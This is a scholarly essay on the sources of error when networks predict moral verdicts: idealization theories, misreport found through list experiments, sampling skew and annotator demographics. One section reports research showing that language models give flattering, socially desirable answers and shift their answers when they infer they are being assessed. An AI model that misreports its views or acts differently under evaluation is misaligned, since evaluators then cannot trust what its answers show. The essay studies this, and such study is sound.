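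David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can affect people's desires differently depending on how someone presents them. A table of death rates and a film from inside the shed might give a shopper much the same information but have quite different effects. Connie Rosati argued that what a life is like depends partly on the personality of the person living it, so no single adviser could appreciate every life from the inside.

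This helps explain why order might matter even in the long run. Someone who has spent a month in a chicken shed may never again enjoy a roast like someone who has never thought about where it came from. If that enjoyment is relevant, a person who visits the shed first will lack one of the relevant facts. The objection is serious for Firth, whose observer is supposed to imagine everyone's experience at once. Sobel notes that Lewis requires only a completely accurate imagination, not knowledge of every truth. That may be nearly achievable for a verdict on one dinner, but it is much harder for a choice between whole lives.

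### What justifies idealizing at all

David Enoch's paper "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges the whole approach of defining goodness by what people would endorse under ideal conditions. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If it did, a slow watch would be as good as any other. Enoch thinks the same goes for desires and approvals. We have an obvious reason to improve them if they are meant to detect an independent truth about value, but on response-dependent views they aren't.

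One answer is that idealized responses give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch replies that many theories could be made to fit the results we want, so a theory needs some other support. Lewis suggested another answer based on ordinary practice, which is that people who are unsure whether something is good do try to imagine it more fully. But Enoch thinks they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover.

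If he is right, choosing between idealizations also becomes harder. Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, argues that "there is no way to choose between them" without looking at their results, and judging those results requires some other standard.

Sobel's reply starts with a careful test of which ice cream flavour you like best. It might have you rinse your mouth between samples and taste them in different orders, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. The testers don't need to know the right answer in advance, only to make sure that you are reacting to the ice cream itself. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Sobel's reason for idealizing is that informed desires are "more genuinely for their object".

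This seems to answer Enoch's challenge for knowledge and imagination. It also lets us compare procedures by how accurately people see what they are judging under each one. But it doesn't justify requiring impartiality. A shopper who cares only about dinner can know exactly what the shed is like and still want the chicken. Firth needs a separate reason for requiring disinterest, perhaps that a partial reaction isn't a moral one.

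Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't defeat the proposal that people are mistaken in thinking of value as independent of them, and that idealized responses are the best replacement for that idea. Sobel observes that Lewis and Brandt, among others, offered their theories in roughly this spirit.

### Overlap, self-correction and relativity

Even if we can't narrow the acceptable procedures down to one, their results may overlap. Carlsmith expects hardly any of his plausible idealized selves to devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagree about what galaxy Joe is building. So it would be a mistake for him to devote himself to either. Many useful words, such as "bald", similarly have clear cases even though nobody can say exactly where they stop applying.

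Other philosophers try to derive the ideal conditions from standards people already use to correct themselves, as Ben-Moshe does with Adam Smith's impartial spectator. An earlier work by Kawall, *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity*, starts with the ideals of psychologically healthy people. These ideals determine which traits make someone a semi-ideal observer. The ideals of semi-ideal observers then determine which traits make an observer fully ideal, and an act is right if such a virtuous observer would declare it right.

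Kawall avoids the circle because the process begins with actual people. The process also excludes brainwashing if healthy people don't admire the traits that brainwashing produces. But some healthy people would want the observer to be tender-hearted and others would want it to be tough, and the two observers might disagree about the chicken. Carlsmith could also ask why there should be two stages and not five. Starting from people's own standards probably narrows the range of acceptable procedures, but I see no reason to expect it to leave only one.

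A third reply accepts that people can reach different verdicts without anyone being mistaken. *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?* (Egan, 2021) compares several versions of this idea. According to one of them, relationalism, "it's wrong" means something like "it's wrong by the standards of people like me". A vegetarian who says eating chicken is wrong and a butcher who denies it can then both be right, but they aren't contradicting each other.

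Egan has defended a different version, de se relativism, on which they do hold incompatible views. In his example, to accept that Vegemite is tasty is to attribute to yourself a disposition to enjoy it. Nobody can consistently both accept and reject the claim, but one person can be right to accept it and another right to reject it. On Lewis's theory, the corresponding disposition is one to desire, under ideal conditions, to desire something. Egan isn't sure that one account suits every subject, and this worries him because he has argued for the same account of several subjects.

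Even if we accept relativity, people can still be wrong. The butcher, for example, can be wrong about what he would desire to desire if he fully imagined the shed, or, on Street's view, about what follows from his own values.

If moral verdicts are relative, a network's output "it's wrong" can be correct for one user and incorrect for another. The correctness of a forecast that 70 per cent of people would call the purchase wrong under stated conditions doesn't depend on the user, so the vegetarian and the butcher could both accept it.

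### Measuring error against a range

If the share of people who would call meat-eating wrong depends on the idealizing procedure c, we can write it as z_c(P), and the model's error becomes

E(c) = M − z_c(P)

This gives one error for each acceptable procedure. Suppose the acceptable procedures give shares from 55 to 80 per cent, as in the shed example. The table shows the errors of four predictions, in percentage points, at both ends of the range and at the original figure of 70.

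| Model's prediction | If the idealized share is 55% | If it is 70% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −25 | −40 | −50 |
| 45% | −10 | −25 | −35 |
| 62% | +7 | −8 | −18 |
| 70% | +15 | 0 | −10 |

The prediction of 62 per cent has no definite error. Depending on which acceptable procedure we use, it could be 7 points too high or 18 too low, so we can't say whether it should be higher or lower. A prediction of 30 per cent, however, is at least 25 points too low on every acceptable procedure.

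All of the indefiniteness comes from the idealization gap. Fit error, misreport and sampling skew, as we calculated them, concern what actual people wrote and thought, so they are still +2, +6 and +9 points, or +17 together. The idealization gap was −25 but now lies between −35 and −10, so we can still say that people's present verdicts are too lenient about meat, though not by how much. Adding the other 17 points gives a total error between −18 and +7.

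Some comparisons between models also hold whichever acceptable procedure is used. When the engineer in the worked example reweighted the text so that each group counted for half, the prediction fell from 62 to 47, because the two groups' misreports then cancelled out as well. The new prediction was worse under every acceptable procedure, since even a share of 55 is closer to 62 than to 47. But whether 62 is a better prediction than 70 depends on the idealized share. It is better if the share is below 66 and worse if the share is above 66.

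A verdict can be definite even when the share isn't. Under the simple majority rule of the worked example, every share from 55 to 80 per cent makes meat-eating wrong, so a model that predicts 62 gives the correct verdict. If the range ran from 45 to 80 per cent, the verdict would be indefinite too.

This differs from being unsure of a definite answer. If we knew that one procedure was correct but not what it would produce, a range of 55 to 80 would express our ignorance, and better evidence could narrow it. If the procedures really are equally good, the range would remain even if we knew the result of each. A developer who needs a single number might choose 67.5 as a sensible compromise, since it is never more than 12.5 points from an acceptable answer, but it wouldn't be an estimate of the true share.

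The ends of the range are also less precise than they look, because people will disagree about which procedures are acceptable. The range may also have gaps. If only three procedures are acceptable and they give 55, 70 and 80 per cent, a prediction of 62 is at least 7 points away from each of them.

### What each view does with a split

Firth's theory is the most vulnerable to disagreement among ideal observers. If they would react in opposite ways to buying the chicken, the purchase is neither right nor wrong, so the network is mistaken whether it outputs "it's wrong" or "it's right". Someone who thinks that such claims presuppose agreement could say instead that they are neither true nor false, in which case no verdict the network gives about the purchase can be correct.

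One dissenting ideal observer is enough to prevent a single verdict, however large the majority. The disagreement could even arise from one person. If a shopper could become an ideal observer by two routes that lead to opposite reactions, Firth's definition would cover both resulting observers. Smith faces much the same problem, since he requires every possible fully rational agent to agree.

On Lewis's theory, the effect of a split depends on who "we" are. If "we" means all of humanity, and 30 per cent of people wouldn't desire to desire an end to meat-eating, then ending it isn't a value everyone shares. It may still be a value for the other 70 per cent when they speak for people like themselves. If a network doesn't specify whose values it predicts, its output may be true when one person repeats it and false when another does.

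Values in Lewis's sense can also conflict within one person. Nolan reports Lewis's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning they share no common scale, and that even God could not pursue some without betraying others. Someone might fully imagine both the bird's life and a poor family's dinner, and value relieving each kind of hardship without ranking one above the other. More information wouldn't produce a ranking, and a network that output one would be adding something the standard doesn't contain.

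Street's view easily allows for different people reaching different verdicts, since each person's standard comes from their own values. The hard cases are the 25 per cent whose verdict depends on what they learn first. If a shopper's values and the facts support both verdicts equally well, a network that predicts either one for that shopper hasn't made a mistake. Predicting "it's okay" is still an error for the 55 per cent who would call the purchase wrong whatever order they learned the facts in.

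Contractualists may be able to justify a principle even if people go on disagreeing. Scanlon compares people's objections to a principle, so he doesn't need them all to reach the same verdict on meat. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating chicken may have only a weak objection to paying slightly more for birds from better sheds. If others have a serious objection to the present sheds, a principle requiring better ones could be justified even if the split over meat stayed at 70 to 30.

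Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, the parties can't disagree with one another, but the description of their situation is still unsettled, including whether they know that they are human. Settling it by reflective equilibrium means deciding how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong judgement about a case. If several ways of weighing them are equally defensible, they might support different descriptions, and the parties might agree unanimously under each description but choose different principles from one to the next.

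## Misreport and insincerity in what people write

In the worked example about meat, 60 per cent of group A sincerely think that eating meat is wrong, but 70 per cent write that it is. In group B, 30 per cent think so and 20 per cent write it. If nobody in A hides an objection, the extra 10 points come from the 40 per cent who have none, so a quarter of them claim an objection they don't have. If nobody in B invents one, a third of the people who object write that eating meat isn't wrong. An error of 10 points in a group's total can therefore mean that a large part of a minority is misreporting.

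When some people write nothing, their silence changes the mix of people in the data, so this is sampling skew rather than misreport or insincerity.

### From mind to page

Suppose Ruth lives in a cattle-farming town and belongs to group B. Her verdict can change at several points before it enters a network's training data.

A person may not know her own moral view. She might hate driving past the slaughterhouse but sincerely tell a friend that she has no objection to eating meat. If she does think eating meat is wrong and has never admitted this to herself, she misreports her view without lying.

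Even if Ruth knows her verdict, she may write a different one because of who will read it. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a question's sensitivity distorts someone's answer only if the person has an audience in mind, thinks the audience could find out the answer, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer for giving a different one. Ruth meets all four conditions if she posts under her own name in the town's online group. On an anonymous forum her neighbours can't identify her, but she is also her own audience, and she may not want to see herself as someone who eats what she condemns.

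People who give an unwelcome answer can face embarrassment, lost business or prison. The economist Timur Kuran calls misstating one's preferences under such pressure "preference falsification", and argues that it can make a widely disliked policy look popular. People who hide a preference often have to hide what they know as well. If Ruth hides her opinion of chicken farming from her neighbours, she also can't describe the chicken shed where she once worked, because they would guess her opinion from the description.

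Misreport in group A may have more to do with reward. A student with vegan friends might write that meat is murder to show whose side he is on, though he privately thinks eating it is a minor fault. He might write something much milder to a grandfather who keeps pigs.

Much of what people write isn't meant to state their own verdict. Someone jokes that "anyone who microwaves fish at work belongs in prison", a novelist writes a butcher's speech defending his trade, and a press officer writes that the company's chickens live well. Each may be writing down a verdict they don't hold, without deceiving anyone.

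### Estimating what people hide

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without revealing any one person's answer. In a 2022 memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, Timothy Frye and colleagues describe one from January 2015 about support for Vladimir Putin. They randomly divided about 1,600 Russians into two groups. One group saw the names of three other politicians, and the other saw the same three names plus Putin's. Everyone said how many of the politicians they supported, but not which.

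The average count in each group is the sum of the shares of people who support each name. The averages were 1.11 without Putin and 1.92 with him, so the estimated share who supported him was

1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

or 81 per cent. When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent said they supported him. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the list estimate runs from 70 to 91 per cent, so the five-point difference may be due to chance.

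The subtraction assumes that people count Putin if and only if they support him, and that his name doesn't affect how they count the others. Frye's team checked the method with Fidel Castro, whom Russians had little reason to fear discussing. In March 2021 the list put Castro's support at 34 per cent, while 56 per cent said directly that they supported him. One list that month put Putin's support at 40 per cent, against 63 per cent from the direct question. The gap was almost the same for Castro (22 points) as for Putin (23), so people apparently undercount when a list gets longer, and Putin's gap is weak evidence of widespread fear.

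But the lists showed no undercount for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader the government had just arrested. Either the undercount varies from name to name, or many people were hiding their support for Navalny and the two errors cancelled out. So subtracting Castro's 22 points from every result wouldn't be safe.

*Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) found clearer signs of fear. The researchers surveyed 3,000 Russians, recruited through a site for online workers, six weeks into the invasion of Ukraine. Asked directly, 68 per cent supported the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine, but the list estimate was 53 per cent. Among the half of the sample less willing to take risks, the figures were 66 and 46 per cent, while in the other half the method made little difference. If the length of the list had caused an undercount, it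 should have affected both halves. The published version, *Solid support or secret dissent?*, reports 71 per cent support when people were asked directly and 61 per cent by the list method, with the most falsification among people who get their news mainly from television. The researchers think some of these people were conforming to what they took to be the proper opinion.

People may misreport less when asked moral questions in democracies. Blair and colleagues pooled 264 list experiments in which the researchers had expected people to overstate or understate something. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, calculated as the direct-question result minus the list estimate.

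| Topic | Expected misreport | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | +14 | 7 to 21 |
| Voting in elections | Overstated | +7 | −1 to 14 |
| Selling one's vote | Understated | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | +4 | −2 to 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | −1 | −7 to 4 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Understated | −1 | −8 to 6 |

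The three results on prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, and other evidence points the other way. *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment* reports an experiment on 2,516 Americans, who all answered privately and anonymously on a computer. Some were also questioned with a veiled method that made it impossible to recover any individual's answers. In the journal version, this group was 67 per cent more likely to report disapproval of an openly gay manager. This is a relative increase, and the sample wasn't representative. The two findings are compatible because the average of −1 covers studies that vary widely. Blair and colleagues expect the true figure for a new question about sexual orientation to fall between −22 and +20.

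Randomized response, which Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance instead of a list to hide people's answers. In a simple version, everyone tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 65 per cent say "yes", about 50 points of that come from heads. The other 15 come from the half of the sample who got tails, so about 30 per cent of people hold the view. This assumes that people follow the coin toss. If some won't say "yes" to an ugly question even on heads, the view looks rarer than it is.

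Misreport can also make statements less informative without moving the average. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) compared the sensitive political views that college students gave in private and in public. According to Orlando's *Political opinions under pressure*, the public statements were 30 to 50 per cent less informative than the private ones. If nearly everyone writes the approved answer, we learn little about any one student from what they wrote.

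### Hypothetical and real choices

Another way to look for misreport is to compare what people say they would do with what they do when the choice is real. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, 2018) made this comparison. In the laboratory, 192 students each faced a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but only 12 students said afterwards that they had been certain of this. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

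Sixteen per cent of the students who faced real mice let the five mice take the shock, compared with 34 per cent of those who only imagined the choice. The first group had also rated ten hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas a week or two earlier. Those ratings didn't predict who would press the button, but they did predict how much people doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

Bostyn's team suggest that people may use hypothetical answers to signal virtue. The students may also have made an honest mistake, misjudging what they would do because they had never faced anything like this. An earlier experiment that Bostyn's team cite fits the wish to look good more closely, because people were more willing to hurt someone for money in reality than they said they would be in a hypothetical version.

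None of this measures misreport directly, because a person's choice can differ from their moral verdict. A student might sincerely think it wrong to press the button and still press it while the clock is running. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) replied in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that moral judgements are worth studying whether or not they predict behaviour. A network that predicts verdicts needs those judgements.

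Newer results also weaken the 2018 finding. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024) gave 438 people a dilemma that involved minor but real physical harm. Another version of the paper, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, reports that answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted the real choices. Each participant chose twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the harm more evenly. Someone who spares the five and then spares the one may have held the same view about fairness both times, so even a real choice doesn't reliably show a person's moral verdict.

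### Outrage that readers reward

Much of the moral language on the internet is written for an audience that can respond within seconds. Brady and McLoughlin (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. Users whose outraged posts got likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later, and two experiments with 240 people supported this finding. The effect was strongest for people with politically moderate networks, according to the British Psychological Society's summary.

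This doesn't show that the outrage was fake, since approval might make people feel more outrage as well as express more. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, addressed the question more directly. They asked people how outraged they were soon after they posted, then asked others to judge the same posts. The readers inferred more outrage than the writers reported. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage also led people to overestimate the outrage of whole groups and to expect more hostile communication.

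A network can learn verdicts that are too harsh in two ways. It can train on posts that their writers made harsher for an audience, and a few writers produce most of the posts. It can also train on crowdworkers' labels of how strongly a writer condemns something, which are too high because readers overestimate the condemnation even when the writer was candid.

### Why a network learns the report

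Imagine two towns. In the first, 70 per cent of people think eating meat is wrong, and all of them say so in writing. In the second, 60 per cent think and write this, and another 10 per cent write it without believing it. If everything else people write is identical, the two towns produce the same text. The training objective depends only on the text, so training produces the same network for both.

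A network can tell sincere sentences from insincere ones only if the surrounding text differs, as it often does. A butcher's speech in a novel comes with quotation marks and chapter headings, and a joke about fish is followed by laughing replies. A network has to use such cues to predict text well, because a butcher in a novel goes on to say different things than a campaigner would. It can also learn that what people write under their own names differs from what they write on anonymous forums.

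Ruth's post in the town group has no such cue and reads just like a post from a neighbour who really has no objection. The network may still have learned something about people like her, because its training text includes memoirs and diaries in which people admit what they once hid, and probably papers on list experiments too. If asked how many people in such a town secretly object to meat, it might give a sensible estimate. But its best prediction of what the next resident will write includes the pretence.

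### Socially desirable answers from language models

Language models also give flattering answers of their own. After a chatbot has learned to predict text, developers train it further, which can move its answers away from anything in the original data. This shift is part of the fit error, but it is easy to confuse with misreport because both tend to make answers sound more respectable.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven models with people on surveys designed to make misreport less likely. In one, about 500 Germans imagined being landlords and rated how likely they would be to invite applicants to view a property. Each applicant had a random combination of traits, such as occupation, hobby and gender, so respondents were never asked outright what they thought of trans people. On a five-point scale, they rated trans women 0.21 points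 lower and trans men 0.20 points lower than otherwise similar men who weren't trans.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave similar results before its further training (−0.18 and −0.21). After that training, it rated both groups 0.05 points higher than the other men. Not every model followed this pattern. Mistral 7B, for example, favoured trans applicants even before further training. When Weeber and colleagues gave the models a test with ambiguous questions about people from different groups, their wrong answers still tended to follow stereotypes. The researchers suggest that words like "trans" trigger a habit of positive answers learned in the later training, but they didn't test this directly. The models were fairly small and old by late 2026, so leading models may behave differently.

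Personality questionnaires show a similar tendency. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) asked nine models to answer as invented characters whose personalities were known in advance. On ordinary rating scales, the models made the characters look considerably better than their intended personalities warranted. This shift shrank when the models had to choose between two statements that were about equally flattering, and their answers still mostly reflected the intended personalities. Earlier work cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that models shift towards socially desirable answers when they can infer that they are being assessed. A chatbot's questionnaire answers can therefore contain two errors, one from the people who wrote the training text and one from the chatbot's later training.

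### Corrections and what they assume

The easiest correction is to give more weight to anonymous text. This assumes that people misreport because others can identify them. The correction won't help with a verdict that Ruth hides from herself, and the study of attitudes to gay managers suggests that ordinary anonymity doesn't remove all fear of other people. Anonymous forums also have audiences, some of which reward cruelty.

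Filtering out jokes, fiction and advertising assumes that software can recognize them and that they contain no sincere views. The second assumption is doubtful, because people often use a joke or a fictional character to express a view they wouldn't state outright.

An engineer could also run a list experiment and adjust the network's prediction by the estimated misreport. For group A, that would mean subtracting 10 points. But list experiments are much less precise than direct questions. For 2,000 people and an evenly divided question, Blair and colleagues calculate a standard error of 1.1 points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list experiment. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. With 1,000 people, the misreport has to exceed 5.6 points before the list experiment is likely to be more accurate than the direct question, according to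 *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. Better designs reduce these numbers, but testing every question in a large moral dataset is still impractical, and the table of results shows why an engineer can't apply one topic's correction to another.

Even with a perfect estimate that 10 people in every 100 are pretending, the engineer could correct only the overall share, because the estimate doesn't identify which people they are. That may be enough for a network that predicts percentages, but not for one that predicts how a particular person's verdict would change with better information. Someone who only pretends to object to meat may react quite differently to a visit to a chicken shed from someone who means it.

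Asking annotators to choose between equally respectable answers, as Okada's team did with models, assumes that everyone agrees on what is respectable, but different groups disagree about this. Two statements about meat that seem equally respectable to vegans could have an obvious right answer in a cattle town.

### When candour would make the data worse

Misreport is an evidence error on every view that makes people's sincere attitudes relevant. Firth and Brandt can treat what people really approve of as evidence of what better-placed judges would approve of. A false report makes that evidence worse but doesn't change what the judges would approve of. On Street's view, what is right for Ruth depends on her own values, so the network needs evidence of what she really values.

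Lewis's standard is what we would desire to desire, so even a sincere moral verdict can express a different attitude from the one he cares about. A man might sincerely call meat-eating wrong because his church teaches it, yet have no desire to want to give it up.

On Lewis's theory, an insincere answer can even be better evidence of what someone values than a sincere one. Take a landlord who would rather not rent to a trans applicant but is ashamed of this and wishes he felt otherwise. If he answers that he would be likely to invite her, he misreports what he would do, but his answer fits what he desires to desire. If he gives the same answer only because he is afraid of a fine, it isn't evidence of what he desires to desire. A network given only the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

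Misreport can also bring the data closer to the standard on other views. Suppose 30 per cent of people privately disapprove of a gay manager, 18 per cent say so, and only 5 per cent would disapprove under ideal conditions. The reported figure is then 13 points from the standard and the private figure is 25 points from it, so making everyone candid would nearly double the error.

But social pressure doesn't always push that way. In the example about meat, 80 per cent of group A would object under ideal conditions. 60 per cent actually object and 70 per cent say they do, so exaggeration brings the group's answers closer to what it would endorse. In group B, 60 per cent would object under ideal conditions, but 30 per cent actually object and only 20 per cent say so, so concealment takes the group's answers further away. Pressure moves what people say towards whatever their audience approves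 of, and the Russians who hid their opposition to the invasion were probably hiding the better-informed view.

### Reasons fit for the public

Scanlon's contractualism might seem to favour what people say in public, because it requires principles that people can justify to one another. A landlord who turns away trans applicants because he dislikes them can't offer them that as a justification. If he has to explain himself publicly, he will probably leave out the dislike and look for a reason they might accept. Public statements would then come closer to Scanlon's standard than private preferences do.

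Critics could reply that people choose the reasons they give in public for how acceptable they will sound. The full title of *Disguising Prejudice* refers to popular rationales as excuses for intolerant expression. The landlord might say he is worried about the neighbours. For Scanlon, though, the landlord's motive for raising an objection doesn't settle how strong it is. A worry about the neighbours may be a weak objection, but it would be just as weak if he were sincere. Insincerity matters more for a method that treats the number of people giving a reason as a sign of its strength, as a network trained on their text might.

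The more serious difficulty is that people who write in public adjust to whoever can reward or punish them, while Scanlon's test requires justification to everyone a principle affects. These are often different people. Ruth's neighbours can make her life unpleasant, but a chicken or a slaughterhouse worker three counties away can't. Public reasons are probably closer to Scanlon's standard when the powerful audience is also the affected group. Otherwise, fear may keep out the objections that would count most, and losing just one of them can change the verdict even if everyone else writes candidly.

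Rawls dealt with part of this problem by admitting only considered judgements into reflective equilibrium, which excludes judgements people make when they are frightened or stand to gain from the answer. That would rule out a frightened Russian's support for the war, and probably a post its writer sharpened to get likes. But the text alone often doesn't show which posts to exclude.

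## Whose verdicts the data contain

In the worked example about meat, group A was half of the constituency but wrote 80 per cent of the training text. With two groups, sampling skew follows a simple formula:

skew = (A's share of the data − A's share of the constituency) × (A's figure − B's figure)

With the groups' sincere figures of 60 and 30 per cent, the skew is (0.8 − 0.5) × (60 − 30) = 9 points. If the two groups held the same views, the skew would be zero however little B wrote. So for each filter between the constituency and the training set, we need to know how many people it removes and how different their verdicts are. Researchers know much more about how many people are missing than about their verdicts, because those people have usually left few verdicts to compare.

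### Who is online

People who can't read or write appear in text mainly through other people's descriptions. UNESCO counts 739 million such young people and adults, 63 per cent of them women, according to Haber's *UNESCO 60. yılda açıkladı* (2026), a Turkish news report. The world's literacy rate has risen from 65 per cent in 1975 to 88 per cent, but the next generation may not close the gap quickly. The World Literacy Foundation's *International Literacy Day* (2026) cites an estimate that 70 per cent of 10-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't understand a simple written text.

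People also need an internet connection. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion don't. Usage is 82 per cent in cities and 63 per cent in the countryside, where more people presumably keep and kill their own animals. It is 79 per cent among men and 74 per cent among women, and 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones.

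The gap in internet use between rich and poor countries can skew the data much more than the gap between men and women. If there are equal numbers of men and women, men make up 51.6 per cent of internet users. Even if men's and women's verdicts differed by 30 points, the skew would be only 0.016 × 30, or about half a point. If a rich country and a poor one have equal populations and the usage rates above, the rich country has 74 per cent of their internet users, and the same 30-point difference would cause a skew of about 7 points.

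### Who writes most

Most people who are online write very little. Pew Research Center (2019) linked survey answers to Twitter accounts and found that the most active 10 per cent of American adult users wrote 80 per cent of the tweets. On average, a user in that group wrote 36 times as much as a user outside it. In a later count that included retweets and replies, Pew found that the most active 25 per cent produced 97 per cent of tweets in the summer of 2021.

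Political writing may be even more concentrated. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of users produce over 90 per cent of online political content, and warns that a small, busy group can make its views look widely shared. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, describes the same pattern, in which most users read political posts and a tiny minority write them.

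How badly this skews a network that learns from such posts depends on how much the frequent writers' verdicts differ from other users'. In the Twitter data, frequent writers were 10 per cent of users and wrote 80 per cent of the tweets, so the first factor in the formula is 0.7. A 5-point difference in verdicts would cause a skew of 3.5 points, and a 30-point difference a skew of 21. Pew Research Center found only modest differences in many attitudes between frequent tweeters and other users, so the smaller figure may be nearer the truth for many questions. But the frequent tweeters were much more likely to be women and to tweet about politics, and I expect larger differences on the subjects that keep people posting.

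Training text also includes books and journalism, which even fewer people write. A novelist may contribute 100,000 words, while a reader who disagreed with the novel may contribute none.

### Which text survives collection

Developers train models on only some of what people write. Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) report in *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* that English made up 93 per cent of the training text for OpenAI's models of that period, and that 60 per cent of the text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. Newer models probably have a broader mix, but developers rarely publish the details.

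Filters can remove more of some groups' writing than of others'. Google trained T5, the language model Delphi was built from, on a collection of English web pages called C4. To keep out obscenity, Google's researchers deleted every page that contained a word on a banned list. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues found that this rule removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6 per cent in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed, although many of them contained nothing obscene. The rule would presumably also have removed a slaughterhouse worker's memoir if the writer swore once.

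The Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, passed through further filters. Its largest source is *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote in response to short descriptions of situations. Over half of the roughly 104,000 situations came from two Reddit forums, and the rest came from short stories and the titles of an advice column. The researchers used keywords to screen out the worst material from one of the forums, and workers could skip anything dark or disturbing. These filters affect both which situations the network learns about and whose verdicts it learns.

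### Who gets hired to judge

*Social Chemistry 101* supplied about 1.5 million of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million items, and 137 people wrote and labelled its rules. Fifty-five per cent were women, 89 per cent were white and 7 per cent were Black. Forty-four per cent had a bachelor's degree, and 94 per cent had spent at least ten years in the United States. They had passed a quiz and a trial period in which the researchers checked every rule they wrote. They were told to describe cultural expectations as if to a five-year-old, which is unlikely to have encouraged unusual opinions. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that most of the rules were labelled by only one annotator each.

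Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi represents a limited part of the population, "educated, white crowdworkers in the US". They tried to reduce its biases by collecting new labels for 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the public demo, many about gender, race or religion. This broadened the range of subjects in the data, but not necessarily the range of people judging them.

To see how much the narrow choice of annotators mattered, *Social Chemistry 101* collected labels from 50 workers for each of 400 rules and looked for demographic differences. Women and city dwellers expected slightly more people to agree with a given judgement, and better-educated workers rated actions slightly more favourably. Social class made no detectable difference. Jiang's team also cite research by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who argues that people's philosophical intuitions are surprisingly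 stable across demographic groups, though Stich and Machery dispute this.

The small differences are reassuring about everyday manners within the United States. But we can't infer much from them about the verdicts of a farmer in rural Nigeria, since everyone compared lived in the United States and had passed the same test.

A bigger sample doesn't solve this. The Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, collected around 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues reported the results in *Nature* in 2018 and warned that participants had selected themselves and were mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties.

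### Comparing models with survey populations

Another approach is to put survey questions to a finished model and see whose answers it matches. In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this with OpinionQA, a set of questions from American opinion polls. The models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and people over 65 were among the worst represented. Durmus and colleagues extended the method to many countries with GlobalOpinionQA. The answers of the model they tested were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language didn't reliably bring the model's answers closer to those of that language's speakers. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues found that GPT resembled a country's population less the more culturally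 distant the country was from the United States (r = −0.70).

Benkler's team asked an OpenAI model of the same period to answer as people of various ages, sexes and nationalities, then scored the answers on a scale from traditional to secular and compared them with the World Values Survey. For Americans, the model's answers explained about 80 per cent of the variation between groups of different age and sex. For Japan, Vietnam and Nigeria, they explained 8, 4 and 1 per cent, and none of these three results was statistically significant. All these figures are rough because there were only about a dozen groups per country.

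The model's average error for Nigeria was the second smallest of the eight countries, even though it had learned nothing detectable about how Nigerians differ from one another. This happened because the model gave fairly traditional answers for almost everyone, and Nigerians' answers are fairly traditional. Its answers for Japanese, Czech and German people were much too traditional, which doesn't fit the simple claim that such models treat everyone as a secular Westerner.

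Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find uneven coverage. Galarnyk and colleagues asked eleven models what share of people would agree with each of the 400 rules and compared the answers with those of the human annotators. All eleven came closest to people under 40, to people who had never married and to people without children. Eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year and the other three to people earning under $30,000, so the income pattern is not simply a bias towards the rich. The results may partly be an artefact, because the researchers used each group's most common answer, which is less noisy in a large group, and most of the dataset's workers were single and childless. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, but the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues found similarly uneven coverage between countries.

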